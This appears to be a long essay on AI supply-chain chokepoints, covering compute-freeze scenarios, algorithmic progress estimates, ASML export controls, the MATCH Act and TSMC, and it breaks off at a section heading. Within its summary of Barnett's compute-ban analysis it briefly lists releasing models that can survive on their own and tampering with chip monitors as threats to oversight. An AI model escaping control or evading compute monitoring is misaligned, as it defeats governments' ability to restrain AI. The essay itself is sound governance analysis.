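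Tarnfilm meets the first condition for a limited time. If it stopped supplying film, its customers would run out after three months and have a substitute after 18 months, so the stoppage would hurt them for 15 months.

Whether the second condition is met depends on how losses are compared, which Dylan's wording does not settle. In those 15 months the customers would fail to make €250 billion worth of accelerators, while Tarnfilm would lose €300 million in sales over the full 18 months. In euros, the customers would lose more than 800 times as much. But €300 million is everything Tarnfilm has, while a large economy could lose €250 billion and carry on.

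Tarnfilm fails the third condition even if nobody retaliates. Its money runs out after two months, a month before its customers run out of film. A bank loan of €240 million would keep it going for all 18 months, but the customers' government could then forbid banks to deal with it. If Tarnfilm's own government paid the bills instead, the company could hold out as long as that government was ready to face pressure over trade or defence. The index is 10,000 in all these cases, so it doesn't measure how long Tarnfilm could hold out.

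Leverage also depends on the size of the demand, which is not part of the three conditions. If inspections would cost the customers €1 billion, accepting them would be far better than losing €250 billion. If Tarnfilm demanded that they make no accelerators for 15 months, agreeing would cost them about as much as refusing, so they would have no reason to agree.

If Tarnfilm only wanted fewer accelerators, it would not need their agreement. It could stop selling, and the second condition would matter only to its owners, who would have to decide whether they could bear the loss. This would still work only if the company stayed closed for more than three months and nobody could force it to reopen or hand over the recipe.

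## How much a stopped input would slow AI, and how soon

Tarnfilm's customers could carry on for three months because they had film in stock. The AI industry has a much larger stock in the accelerators already running in data centres. If a company or government stopped the supply of new ones, the existing ones would all keep running. How soon anyone noticed would therefore depend on how many accelerators there are, how fast that number normally grows and how long they last.

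### The stock and the yearly flow

Epoch AI counts AI chips in units of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. A chip that can do twice as many calculations per second counts as two. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 13 million of those were sold during 2025, tripling the total.

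Not all of the delivered chips were running yet, because data centres need time to install them. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million were running if installation took three months, and 12 million if it took six. If deliveries had stopped on 1 January 2026, running compute would still have grown by between a quarter and two-thirds as data centres installed the chips they already had.

Growth has slowed a little since then. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the growth of compute capacity at 2.6 times in a year, which would bring the stock to around 50 million by the end of 2026. Epoch AI also finds that the capacity chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly six times in 2023.

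Without new deliveries, the stock of chips would wear out slowly, because most of it is new. Epoch AI puts the typical life of an Nvidia AI chip at three to six years. Suppose the stock has tripled every year for a long time and every chip lasts exactly four years. If deliveries stop, about 3% of the stock is gone after one year, 10% after two and a third after three. The rest, delivered in the last year before the stop, fails during the fourth year. Real chips would fail less predictably, and their owners would have good reason to keep them running.

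In a freeze, developers would also have no newer chips to replace their old ones. Leading chips normally stay in use for frontier training until a median of about 3.9 years after their release, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), and then better ones replace them.

### Four orders compared

Four possible orders run from the start of the supply chain to its end. The delays for the two lithography orders are rough judgements because they depend on spare parts and on how well chipmakers improvise.

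| Order | Delay | Effect on training | Effect on deployment | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new lithography machines | Probably a year or more | Growth slows as chip output levels off | None at first, then scarcer and dearer computing | Easy to lift, but factories still lack the machines they missed |
| No servicing of existing machines | Probably weeks to months for chip output, longer for AI | Growth slows further as machines break down | Existing services run on, but expansion slows | Easy early on, harder once many machines need repair |
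| No new AI chips | About three to six months, while data centres install what they have | Growth from new chips stops, while growth from better algorithms continues | Existing services run on, users compete for capacity, and the stock shrinks after some years | Deliveries can resume, but the missing chips take time to make |
| Cloud access switched off | Minutes to hours | Runs on rented chips stop | Services on rented chips stop | Hours or days if the data is intact, though some customers may not return |

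A lithography machine prints chips for years, and each chip then computes for years, so cutting off the supply of new machines limits only the growth of chip production. A cloud customer that is cut off loses its computing power right away, unless it owns chips or has an account elsewhere.

The difference between stopping machines and stopping chips is easiest to see in numbers. Take the 20 million H100-equivalents of end-2025 and ignore wear. If factories could never exceed their 2025 output, they would go on adding about 13 million a year:

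| Millions of H100-equivalents | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock keeps tripling | 20 | 60 | 180 | 540 |
| Output stays at its 2025 level | 20 | 33 | 47 | 60 |
| No new chips | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

If output were held constant, the stock of compute available to AI users would still triple, but it would take three years instead of one, which is a serious slowdown.

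Even the middle row may overstate the effect of halting the supply of new lithography machines. AI chips used more than 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic chip production, according to Epoch AI. A chipmaker with no new lithography machines could therefore make more AI processors by making fewer processors for phones and laptops. Memory makers need lithography machines too, so the shortage might appear first in memory. Chip designers also keep improving their products. The machine-learning performance of a single chip has grown about 1.6 times a year since 2015, though part of that growth came from finer printing and less precise arithmetic, and developers have used up most of the gains from reducing precision.

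Ending servicing would do more damage, because it would reduce the output of machines that factories already own. If enough of these machines broke down, production of new chips would nearly stop.

A war or blockade that closed Taiwan's factories would do the same. Akimitsu puts Taiwan's share of the world's leading-edge logic production at 92%, a figure from 2021, and TSMC still makes nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. But about 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States, by Epoch AI's count of customs records, and it would keep running through a Taiwanese shutdown.

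Switching off cloud access is the only one of the four orders that directly affects existing chips. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Meta, however, uses most of its chips itself. Developers save copies of the unfinished model during training, so if they lose their chips, they can restart from the last copy once they have chips again.

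A government might prefer something between leaving existing chips alone and turning them off. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "pause button" that would combine production quotas, which limit the supply of new chips, with chips that block computing beyond a set amount. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, and that it would take four more years to spread widely enough. Because metering would spread only through new deliveries, a government that first froze the supply of chips would leave the old, unmetered ones in place.

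### Ninefold and threefold growth

Developers can make AI more capable by using more chips or by improving their algorithms and data, which lets them reach the same capability with less computing. Researchers often multiply the amount of computing by this gain in efficiency and call the product effective compute.

If chips triple compute each year and better algorithms triple what that compute achieves, effective compute grows ninefold a year. With the chip supply frozen, better algorithms would still triple effective compute each year, so a ninefold increase would take two years instead of one. The freeze would halve the speed of progress if each ninefold increase counts as an equal step.

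For other rates, the fraction of the normal speed that survives a freeze is

speed left = log a / (log a + log c)

where a is the yearly gain from algorithms and c the yearly gain from chips. A good current value for c is 2.6. Nobody has a good value for a.

At the low end, Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates 1.6 times a year with the data and the size of the model held fixed. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six, from a 2024 study. The best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is about ten, with an 80% chance that the truth is between 2 and 50, and its writer admits that the guess might change with the day and the morning's breakfast. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* arrives at the number in its title. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research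 Institute in Berkeley.)

| Gain from algorithms per year | Source | Growth of effective compute with new chips | Growth without new chips | Speed left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | Gundlach | 4.2× | 1.6× | 33% |
| 3× | The example above | 7.8× | 3× | 53% |
| 10× | Epoch AI | 26× | 10× | 71% |
| 60× | MIRI | 156× | 60× | 81% |

These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Gundlach leaves out gains from better training data, which may account for most of the recent progress. MIRI tracks the cheapest model to reach each level of capability, so its figure mostly measures how quickly latecomers can match what a leader has already done. Matching a leader is easier than going beyond it, partly because a latecomer can train on a stronger model's answers.

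There is also little data. A common method is to plot the compute used by models that reached a given score and measure how fast it falls over time. Because each trend line is based on only a handful of models, this has occasionally produced results like a 30,000-fold fall per year. Epoch AI still thinks "several times per year" is a fair summary, since quite different methods agree on that much.

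### Algorithms that need chips

The formula assumes that researchers would keep finding better algorithms at the same pace after the supply of chips stopped. They would probably slow down, because they use chips to test their ideas.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built this dependence into a model. They measure progress by time horizon, a yardstick from the research organisation METR. An AI agent with a one-hour time horizon succeeds half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. From 2019 to 2025 the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months. The model has two equations:

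Y = F(AC)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is the compute used for training, and A is the factor by which algorithms multiply it. The second equation gives the rate at which A improves, which rises with E, the compute used for experiments. β reflects how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. In the long run, A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Since the time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates over those years, their growth rates must be proportional, so if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon does too.

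To check this, Whitfill and colleagues looked at two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models differ in size but use the same algorithms. If the theory is right, the logarithm of time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with the same slope in both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in 30 data points, or 95% after a correction for models that had too much or too little data for their size. However, the points bent slightly downward at the top, and two families are a small sample.

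Using OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, the model predicts that agents will reach a time horizon of one month in 2033, four years later than a simple extrapolation of the trend. If the agents have to succeed 80% of the time, the delay is seven years. Distant milestones are delayed most, because more of the progress towards them has to happen during the slow period. Allowing for the bend in the data increases the delay for a one-week horizon from two years to seven.

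OpenAI's slowdown is much milder than a freeze, which would slow progress more in the model than in the ninefold example. In the simple case β = 1, a fixed set of chips adds the same amount to efficiency every year instead of multiplying it. Efficiency that had been tripling yearly would then reach 2.1 times its starting level after one year, 3.2 after two and 4.3 after three, instead of 3, 9 and 27. Three years of frozen chips would bring as much progress as eight months of normal growth, compared with 18 months if algorithms were unaffected.

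Another reason to expect algorithmic progress to slow is that some improvements are worth much more on large training runs than on small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments comparing the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer needed about 6 times less compute than the LSTM in very small runs, and about 26 times less in runs thirty times larger. Much of the apparent progress from new inventions may therefore have come from developers using a few old ones at a larger scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates that measured efficiency rose by a factor of about 21,400 between 2017 and 2025, but would have risen by a factor of only 155 if training runs had been frozen at a small size throughout. Efficiency would then have grown roughly 1.9 times a year instead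 of 3.5.

The 1.9 comes from runs far smaller than those a freeze in 2026 would limit developers to, and most of it comes from a single change, the switch to the Transformer. The estimate also extrapolates across a 100,000-fold range of compute, and the experiments left out better data and the later stages of training. Forethought concludes that the evidence could point either way, because larger runs may open up improvements that nobody could have found before.

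The most serious objection is that Whitfill and colleagues assume a shortage of experiments, not of researchers, limits progress. When they add human staff to the model, the result changes little, with halved compute growth cutting time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But the model still assumes that AI systems will not do research so well that progress speeds up on existing chips. If they did, a freeze on new chips would come too late to prevent the speed-up.

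### Moving chips to training

A developer that can't buy more chips can still reassign the ones it has. OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about evenly between inference and research, including training, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If OpenAI moved half of its inference chips to research, its research compute would grow by 50%, equal to about four and a half months of growth at a rate of tripling every year. Moving all of them would double research compute, equal to about seven and a half months of growth at that rate, but OpenAI would have no chips left to run its products.

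Better algorithms would make it easier to move chips from inference to research. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of five to ten a year, or about three after excluding the effects of cheaper hardware and competition. The estimate of three is uncertain, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives it a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8. At a factor of three, OpenAI could serve the same requests a year later with a third of the chips. Inference would then need a sixth of its fleet instead of half, and OpenAI could increase research compute by two-thirds without turning any customers away.

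Demand is unlikely to stay flat, though. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* predicts that in a shortage, the price of the best models would rise and everyday users would move to smaller, cheaper ones, which improve quickly enough that these users may not end up worse off. A freeze on chips would therefore slow deployment too, and the size of the slowdown would depend on how much computing power developers want to keep for themselves.

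The largest developers could also outbid everyone else for existing compute. OpenAI and Anthropic used perhaps 15–20% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five developers with the most compute used less than half. The rest ran smaller developers' models, social media feeds, image generators and much else. If OpenAI and Anthropic raised their joint share from 20% to 80%, they would have four times as much compute even with no new chips. OpenAI's compute has been growing about fourfold a year, so this one-time gain might keep a freeze from slowing the two leaders for a year or so, while everyone else would lose compute from the start.

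### Barnett's closing window

An actor that waits to use its leverage may find that it has less. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett, an AI governance researcher at MIRI, examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they came to want to. His test case is a strict international ban on training runs above a set amount of compute, with all large clusters of AI chips in monitored data centres. People could keep using existing models. He lists 15 developments that would undermine such a ban and rates how hard each would be to undo.

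| Barnett's rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Continued algorithmic progress; new AI methods and longer inference; training a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing one; releasing models that can survive on their own |
| Difficult to reverse | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of chip production; training across many scattered sites; failed limits on research; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
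| Reversible | Tampering with chip monitors; AI companies' political influence; states' refusal of inspections; weak deterrence |

Algorithmic progress is on the first list because nobody can make researchers forget a better method. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a model needs 100,000 chips to train today, the same capability would need only 100 after a little more than six years if the factor is 3, three years if it is 10, and about 20 months if it is 60. A halt to new chips would not affect anyone who already has the 100 chips they need.

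Forethought's argument weakens this part of the case. If many algorithmic improvements help only in large training runs, a firm cap on the size of runs would also slow algorithmic progress, and the cap would keep slowing AI for longer than past rates of progress suggest. Barnett expects that governments would also have to restrict research for restraint to last more than a few months.

Hardware is spreading too. Most AI computing power is still in a fairly small number of large data centres, but the number of chips in smaller countries is growing fast, and some chips disappear from the records. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Barnett thinks governments with enough political will could still recover hidden chips, but might never undo a wide spread of chips among many owners. New chips are much easier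 to track while so few factories make them, and he wants governments to preserve that concentration. He also wants small customers to rent computing power from large cloud companies rather than buy chips.

A released model can't be recalled. The best downloadable models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Even a developer that deleted a dangerous model could not prove to a rival government that no copy remained, since normal training leaves copies on many machines. Barnett therefore puts even training such a model on the almost-impossible list. He counts as dangerous any model that could speed up AI research enough to produce a dangerous successor.

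Dependence on AI leaves the means of controlling it in place but makes them harder to use. Barnett expects restraint to lose support as companies, armies and households build AI into their routines, and considers this difficult but not impossible to reverse. Dependence hinders some of the four orders much more than others. A halt to lithography machines takes nothing away from people who already use AI, while switching off cloud access stops everything that runs there. Growing dependence therefore does most to rule out the cloud order, which acts fastest.

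The ratings are Barnett's own judgements, and he attaches no dates to them. He says that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many or, before a model is trained, what it will be able to do, and he concludes that governments should act early. Someone less worried about AI could accept the whole list and still prefer to wait, because an unnecessary halt would delay useful systems along with dangerous ones.

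## Lithography machines: ASML and the Dutch government

A halt to new EUV machines would take time to affect AI users, but no other company could supply the machines instead. Whether ASML or the Dutch government could sustain the halt depends partly on who else helps make them.

### Tin droplets and mirrors

A lithography machine projects a pattern from a plate called a mask onto a wafer's light-sensitive coating. The coating hardens or softens where the light strikes it, and the factory washes away the soft parts before etching.

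How fine the pattern can be depends mostly on the wavelength of the light:

narrowest line = k × λ / NA

λ is the wavelength. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. The factor k depends on the factory's process and can't fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. ASML's immersion DUV machines use light of 193 nanometres and have an NA of 1.35, while its standard EUV machines use 13.5 nanometres and have an NA of 0.33. With k at 0.3, the narrowest lines are about 43 nanometres wide for DUV and 12 for EUV. Engineers can get below the DUV limit by exposing the same layer several times with shifted patterns, but the extra steps take time and ruin more chips.

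An EUV machine makes its own light from tin because no ordinary lamp gives off enough at 13.5 nanometres. Dylan describes a laser that hits 50,000 droplets of tin a second, each of them twice, and heats them to about 220,000 degrees Celsius. The hot tin then emits extreme ultraviolet light. The light source has more than 450,000 parts, and only Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego, can build it, working with the German laser maker Trumpf.

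Air and glass both absorb this light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and steer the light with mirrors, which only the German company Zeiss can make. Each mirror has hundreds of layers, each nanometres thick, but reflects at most about 70% of the light. Ten reflections leave less than 3%, which is one reason the source has to be so bright.

### How ASML came to be the only maker

ASML owes its monopoly partly to an American budget cut. In 1996 Congress cut the Department of Energy's funding for EUV research, and Intel set up a consortium to continue it. ASML and Zeiss formed another consortium in 1998, and the two consortia merged in 1999. Tensions with Japan kept out Nikon and Canon, the obvious competitors. ASML received a licence to make EUV machines, and in 2001 it bought Silicon Valley Group, the leading American lithography company, which also held a licence. According to Dylan,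 no other lithography company had access to the American patents after that.

A newcomer today would need far more than the patents. Estimates put the cost of developing EUV at tens of billions of dollars. Much of the knowledge is in the heads of ASML's engineers, who work alongside the machines in customers' factories. People learn to replace the wiring around the light source's nozzle, for instance, only by doing it. Canon has worked for years on an alternative that stamps patterns onto the wafer instead of projecting them, but has not found a way to keep the tiny stamps from wearing out.

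ASML depends on foreign suppliers, so other governments could also stop production of its EUV machines. The United States could do so by forbidding Cymer to ship light sources to the Netherlands. Germany could do the same through Zeiss or Trumpf, although EU rules on trade between member states would make a ban hard to defend. None of the three governments could keep production going without the other two. This dependence increases the number of single actors that might be able to slow AI, and it weakens the Dutch government's bargaining position.

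### What ASML could do on its own

ASML sold roughly 300 EUV machines from 2018 to 2025. With this year's 65 or so, about 365 should be in use at the end of 2026 if factories have retired few of them. The 85 planned for 2027 would increase that number by about 23%.

The mildest way ASML could slow AI is by not increasing production. Building 65 machines in 2027 instead of 85 would break no contract and need no licence, and outsiders would struggle to distinguish it from ordinary caution about building too many. The effect on AI would be slight, since the total number of machines installed would still rise by 18%.

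ASML could go further by rationing its machines. It can't meet demand, so it already decides who gets machines first, and it could favour customers that accept conditions on which chips they make. European competition law limits how far a dominant company may favour some customers over others, and a chipmaker made to wait longer would have grounds for a complaint.

If ASML stopped shipping altogether, the world's stock of EUV machines would stay at about 365, and no other company would make up any of the lost supply for years. TSMC, Samsung and Intel could sue over the machines they had ordered. Shareholders could appoint managers who would start selling again, probably long before the shortage had much effect on AI.

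ASML could act faster by withdrawing its engineers and withholding spare parts. Customers have their own technicians and would keep some machines running by stripping others for parts, so the decline would be uneven. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that ASML could also disable its machines in Taiwan remotely if China invaded. The report is weak evidence that ASML could switch off the machines of a customer that wanted to keep them running and had time to prepare, because it concerned an emergency in which ASML and TSMC would both want the machines off.

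Only the Dutch government can impose a halt that binds ASML regardless of who runs it. It decides which machines need an export licence and who gets one, and it can withdraw a licence. In 2019, under heavy American pressure, it blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China at the last minute, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). A government ban would also give ASML a defence if customers sued.

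The state can also block a company's own decisions. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government issued an order under the 1952 Goods Availability Act that gave a minister power to block or reverse decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen. The government suspended the order within two months. But a cabinet that intervened over simple chips for car electronics would be very unlikely to let ASML's board shut down the country's most valuable company on its own.

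### The case for a European veto

Some people conclude from this that nobody can build much larger AI models for long without Europe's tacit consent. ASML and Zeiss are both in the European Union. If the EU banned exports of EUV machines and their optics, no new machines would reach Taiwan, South Korea or the United States. The existing machines would run for a while, then fail one by one for lack of parts and engineers.

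Some politicians have favoured milder versions of this idea. Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister, has suggested that medium-sized countries follow an "ASML strategy" and occupy chokepoints. In November 2022 the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said that Washington could not simply impose export rules on her country, "because the Americans need us too". IO+ reports that some critics complain the Dutch government has let Washington push it around for years despite having Europe's strongest leverage.

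The argument is technically sound, but national governments, not the European Union, grant export licences, so the order would have to come from them. The argument also assumes that a government with control over ASML's exports could resist pressure from the United States. The negotiations of 2022 to 2024 are the closest thing to a test of that assumption, because the United States wanted something from the Dutch that they had good reasons to refuse.

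### Two rules with a long reach

A country's export controls normally cover goods that leave its territory. Two American rules extend further, and both matter for Dutch machines.

Under the de minimis rule, a foreign product comes under American control if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value, usually 25%. For example, a Dutch machine worth €50 million that contains €5 million of such parts has an American share of 10%, so its maker can export it without an American licence. If Washington lowers the threshold for that type of machine to 0%, the maker needs a licence even if the machine contains only one such part.

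Under the foreign direct product rule, goods with no American parts can still come under American control if their maker used American technology or software, or if they came from a plant that depends on it. This rule is far harder to escape than the de minimis rule, which a company can avoid by redesigning its product without American parts. The chips that control ASML's machines, for example, come from companies that design them with American software.

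### The negotiations of 2022 to 2024

The dispute concerned immersion DUV machines, because ASML was already unable to sell EUV machines to China. The two governments sorted the DUV machines by overlay, a measure of how precisely a machine lines up each new pattern with the one beneath it. A lower figure is better. Dylan gives these steps:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States restricts exports of 11 types of its own chipmaking tools and urges allies to follow |
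| January 2023 | President Biden raises DUV machines with Prime Minister Mark Rutte; later that month the two sides reach a deal, which they do not publish |
| June 2023 | The Netherlands requires licences for machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less (ASML's NXT:2000i, 2050i and 2100i) |
| September 2023 | The Netherlands grants licences that let ASML keep shipping to China through January 2024 |
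| October 2023 | The United States sets a 0% de minimis threshold for machines with an overlay between 1.50 and 2.4 nanometres (including the NXT:1970i and 1980i) if they are for advanced chip production |
| January 2024 | The Netherlands revokes licences for the NXT:2050i and 2100i |
| September 2024 | The Netherlands puts its own controls on the second group of machines, and the American rule stops applying to them |
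| December 2024 | The United States uses the foreign direct product rule to control the re-export of ASML machines from third countries |

China bought heavily while it could. ASML reportedly shipped 21 DUV machines there in October 2023 and another 16 in November. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023. Its share of immersion DUV sales rose from 26% to 45% over the same period, then to 70% in 2024.

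The surge angered American officials. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, raised it with ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, in November 2023. One former American official told Dylan that Wennink blamed the Dutch government. Dutch officials had also been surprised by how many machines ASML was selling, and Rutte reportedly reprimanded Wennink in person. ASML and the Dutch government supposedly held this chokepoint together, but they disagreed about how to use it and neither fully knew what the other was doing.

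### What the negotiators remember

Dylan spent a few weeks on research and interviews with senior former American and Dutch officials who had taken part in the talks. One question was whether the Netherlands would have imposed its controls on the same timetable without American pressure. Dylan sorted the answers into categories and searched the transcripts for the reasons officials gave for not using the foreign direct product rule sooner.

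The interviews supported the view that the Dutch government imposed export controls because Washington forced it to. Dutch policy at the time focused more on reducing reliance on Chinese imports than on limiting exports, and the controls were costly. ASML spent €16 billion on suppliers in 2024, most of it in the Netherlands and the rest of the EU.

Former American officials had regarded the foreign direct product rule as available from the start, and one described it as a "pistol on the table". The Biden administration held back mainly because it had promised to repair its alliances and preferred to persuade its allies. Some officials also worried that allies would respond by designing American parts out of their products, but none mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason for delay. Several officials now think they should have moved faster.

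The controls of October 2022, however, hurt American toolmakers first, Lam Research most of all. Alan Estevez, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, said that allies kept asking whether America had "skin in the game", and he called the controls a down payment. The controls also addressed a Dutch complaint that American deposition and etching tools were helping Chinese factories manage without EUV. ASML went on selling to China for months afterwards. Even the 0% rule helped the Dutch government, which could tell Beijing that the Americans had forced it to act.

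Dylan discounts most of this. Washington would not have restricted its own toolmakers unless it expected the controls to hold back Chinese chip production. The two sides had agreed on the timetable in advance, and the extra shipments ended soon after the Americans found out about them. I think the Dutch won time and money for ASML, but by September 2024 Dutch law covered the machines Washington had wanted to restrict.

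The interviews are limited evidence. The text of Dylan's post does not give the number of people interviewed, and the findings come from one dispute. Former officials may prefer to remember acting out of loyalty to allies rather than caution. They were also looking back after the surge in sales, which made patience look foolish. Loyalty is also hard to distinguish from dependence, because a government that needs Dutch machines has a reason to treat the Dutch as friends, even if nobody mentions the machines.

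### The MATCH Act

If friendship with its allies restrained the United States, a government that cared less about them should push harder. Congress began to do so in 2026. On 2 April, members of both parties introduced the MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware) in both houses. It would give allies such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking tools in China. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment, according to the bill's Senate sponsors, cited in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). Biden's officials could choose not to apply such controls, but the bill would take that choice away from their successors if allies missed the deadline.

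The bill's supporters want to stop China from making advanced chips with DUV machines, as it has done since losing access to EUV. Chinese chipmakers bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, according to IO+, and probably have more than 300 in use. By exposing wafers several times, they can use these machines to print advanced chips, including Huawei's Ascend AI processors, though at higher cost and with more waste. As introduced, the bill would have stopped ASML from delivering new machines to China and from providing maintenance, software updates and spare parts for those already there. Chiu (2026), in *Washington’s Overlooked Leverage Over China’s Chip Ambitions*, argues that the United States could act against such servicing under existing rules.

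Estimates of what the MATCH Act would cost ASML depend on what they count. Servicing in China brings in $1 billion to $1.5 billion, while all sales there come to as much as $9 billion. JPMorgan expects the act to cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%, according to 葉 (2026), in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*. ASML already expects China's share of its revenue to fall from nearly a third in 2025 to about 20% in 2026.

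Under decrees issued this year, China can severely punish a foreign company that drops a contract because of another country's sanctions. If the United States ordered ASML to stop servicing machines in China, complying might break Chinese law, even though American law would require it.

The Dutch government has opposed the bill since the spring. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the trade minister, went to Washington in June and said afterwards that export controls work best when countries cooperate out of conviction (NL Times, *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions*, 2026). In November the foreign ministry called measures that reach across borders "unacceptable between partners". Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to", but that the cabinet was preparing for the bill to pass (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to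 curb ASML sales*, 2026).

In early December the Dutch parliament wrote directly to the US Congress about the MATCH Act, an unusual step (Nieuws.nl, *Tweede Kamer vraagt VS exportbeperkingen ASML te stoppen*, 2026). The letter argued that the bill could undermine the technological lead it was meant to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten, who had called the bill "extremely unwise", then announced a letter from the cabinet too (Nieuws.nl, *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML*, 2026). The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies should settle export controls by discussion. None of these statements threatened to withhold EUV machines.

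They had not stopped the bill by 5 December. Two days earlier Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, along with two bills on chip exports. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's was the last approval the sponsors needed, and that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Negotiators had softened an outright ban on servicing restricted machines in China, so that ASML could service them with American permission. Congress planned to hold the final vote before its holiday recess. When European officials complained, the White House replied that the bill was Congress's initiative, so President Trump's support was less certain than the votes in Congress.

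### Selling less to China and selling to nobody

In both disputes, Washington asked the Dutch to give up some customers they wanted to keep. Retaliating by cutting off the United States and its allies would have made little sense for the Dutch. China accounted for 29% of ASML's sales in 2023, and defending that business this way would have put most of the other 71% at risk. American officials could therefore have safely ignored such a threat.

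Lost sales would still hurt a government that wanted the world to make fewer AI chips, but it would be accepting them to achieve its own goal and would need no concession from Washington in return. The interviews provide little evidence of how such a government would fare, because nobody in The Hague was trying to reduce the world's production of AI chips.

The American de minimis rule and foreign direct product rule can forbid a company to sell but can't force it to. If the Netherlands stopped all exports of EUV machines, cutting off Cymer's light sources in response would only make the halt more complete. Washington would have to use other pressure, such as tariffs, sanctions on banks or casting doubt on military protection. It could also use Cymer and the American patents to help a new company build a rival machine, which would take years.

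A general halt would face more opposition, though, than the restrictions on China, which had American backing from the start. It would hit TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea, and Intel and Micron in the United States, and these Dutch allies would all want it to end. China, their main rival, would be the least affected of the large chipmaking countries, because the Netherlands already blocks sales of ASML's EUV machines to China and it has none to lose.

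## Chip fabrication, memory and packaging: TSMC and its few rivals

TSMC buys more of ASML's machines than any other company, so a halt in shipments from the Netherlands would hurt it badly. TSMC could also cut the supply of AI chips itself, and data centres would receive fewer of them within months.

### From design file to finished accelerator

Nvidia, Google and Amazon give TSMC a chip design as a very large file. TSMC makes the masks, prints and etches the wafers, and joins the finished processors to their memory. In CoWoS packaging, the processor and the memory stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a thin slab of silicon whose wiring connects them. A lithography machine can print an area of about 26 by 33 millimetres in one exposure, and TSMC now mass-produces packages five times that size. C.C. Wei, its chairman and chief executive, said in October that he thought no other company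 could do so, according to 张's *台积电法说会*.

TSMC took a record 72.5% of the world's foundry business in the second quarter of 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). Samsung had 5.9% and the Chinese foundry SMIC had 5.4% (蘇, *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*, 2026). Those figures include simple chips for cars and household appliances, so they understate TSMC's position in AI. TSMC makes more than 90% of the advanced processors in AI servers (techsoda, *TSMC Q1 Earnings*). Akimitsu gives a 2025 figure of about 90% for its share of advanced packaging.

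TSMC's American factories also depend on Taiwan for packaging. TSMC plans two packaging sites in Arizona but has been sending all its chips to Taiwan for this step, including the ones it fabricates in the United States, according to AllMind AI's *AI's next bottleneck*. Until the Arizona sites open, a stoppage in Taiwan would keep the American chips from being finished as well.

### Three memory makers

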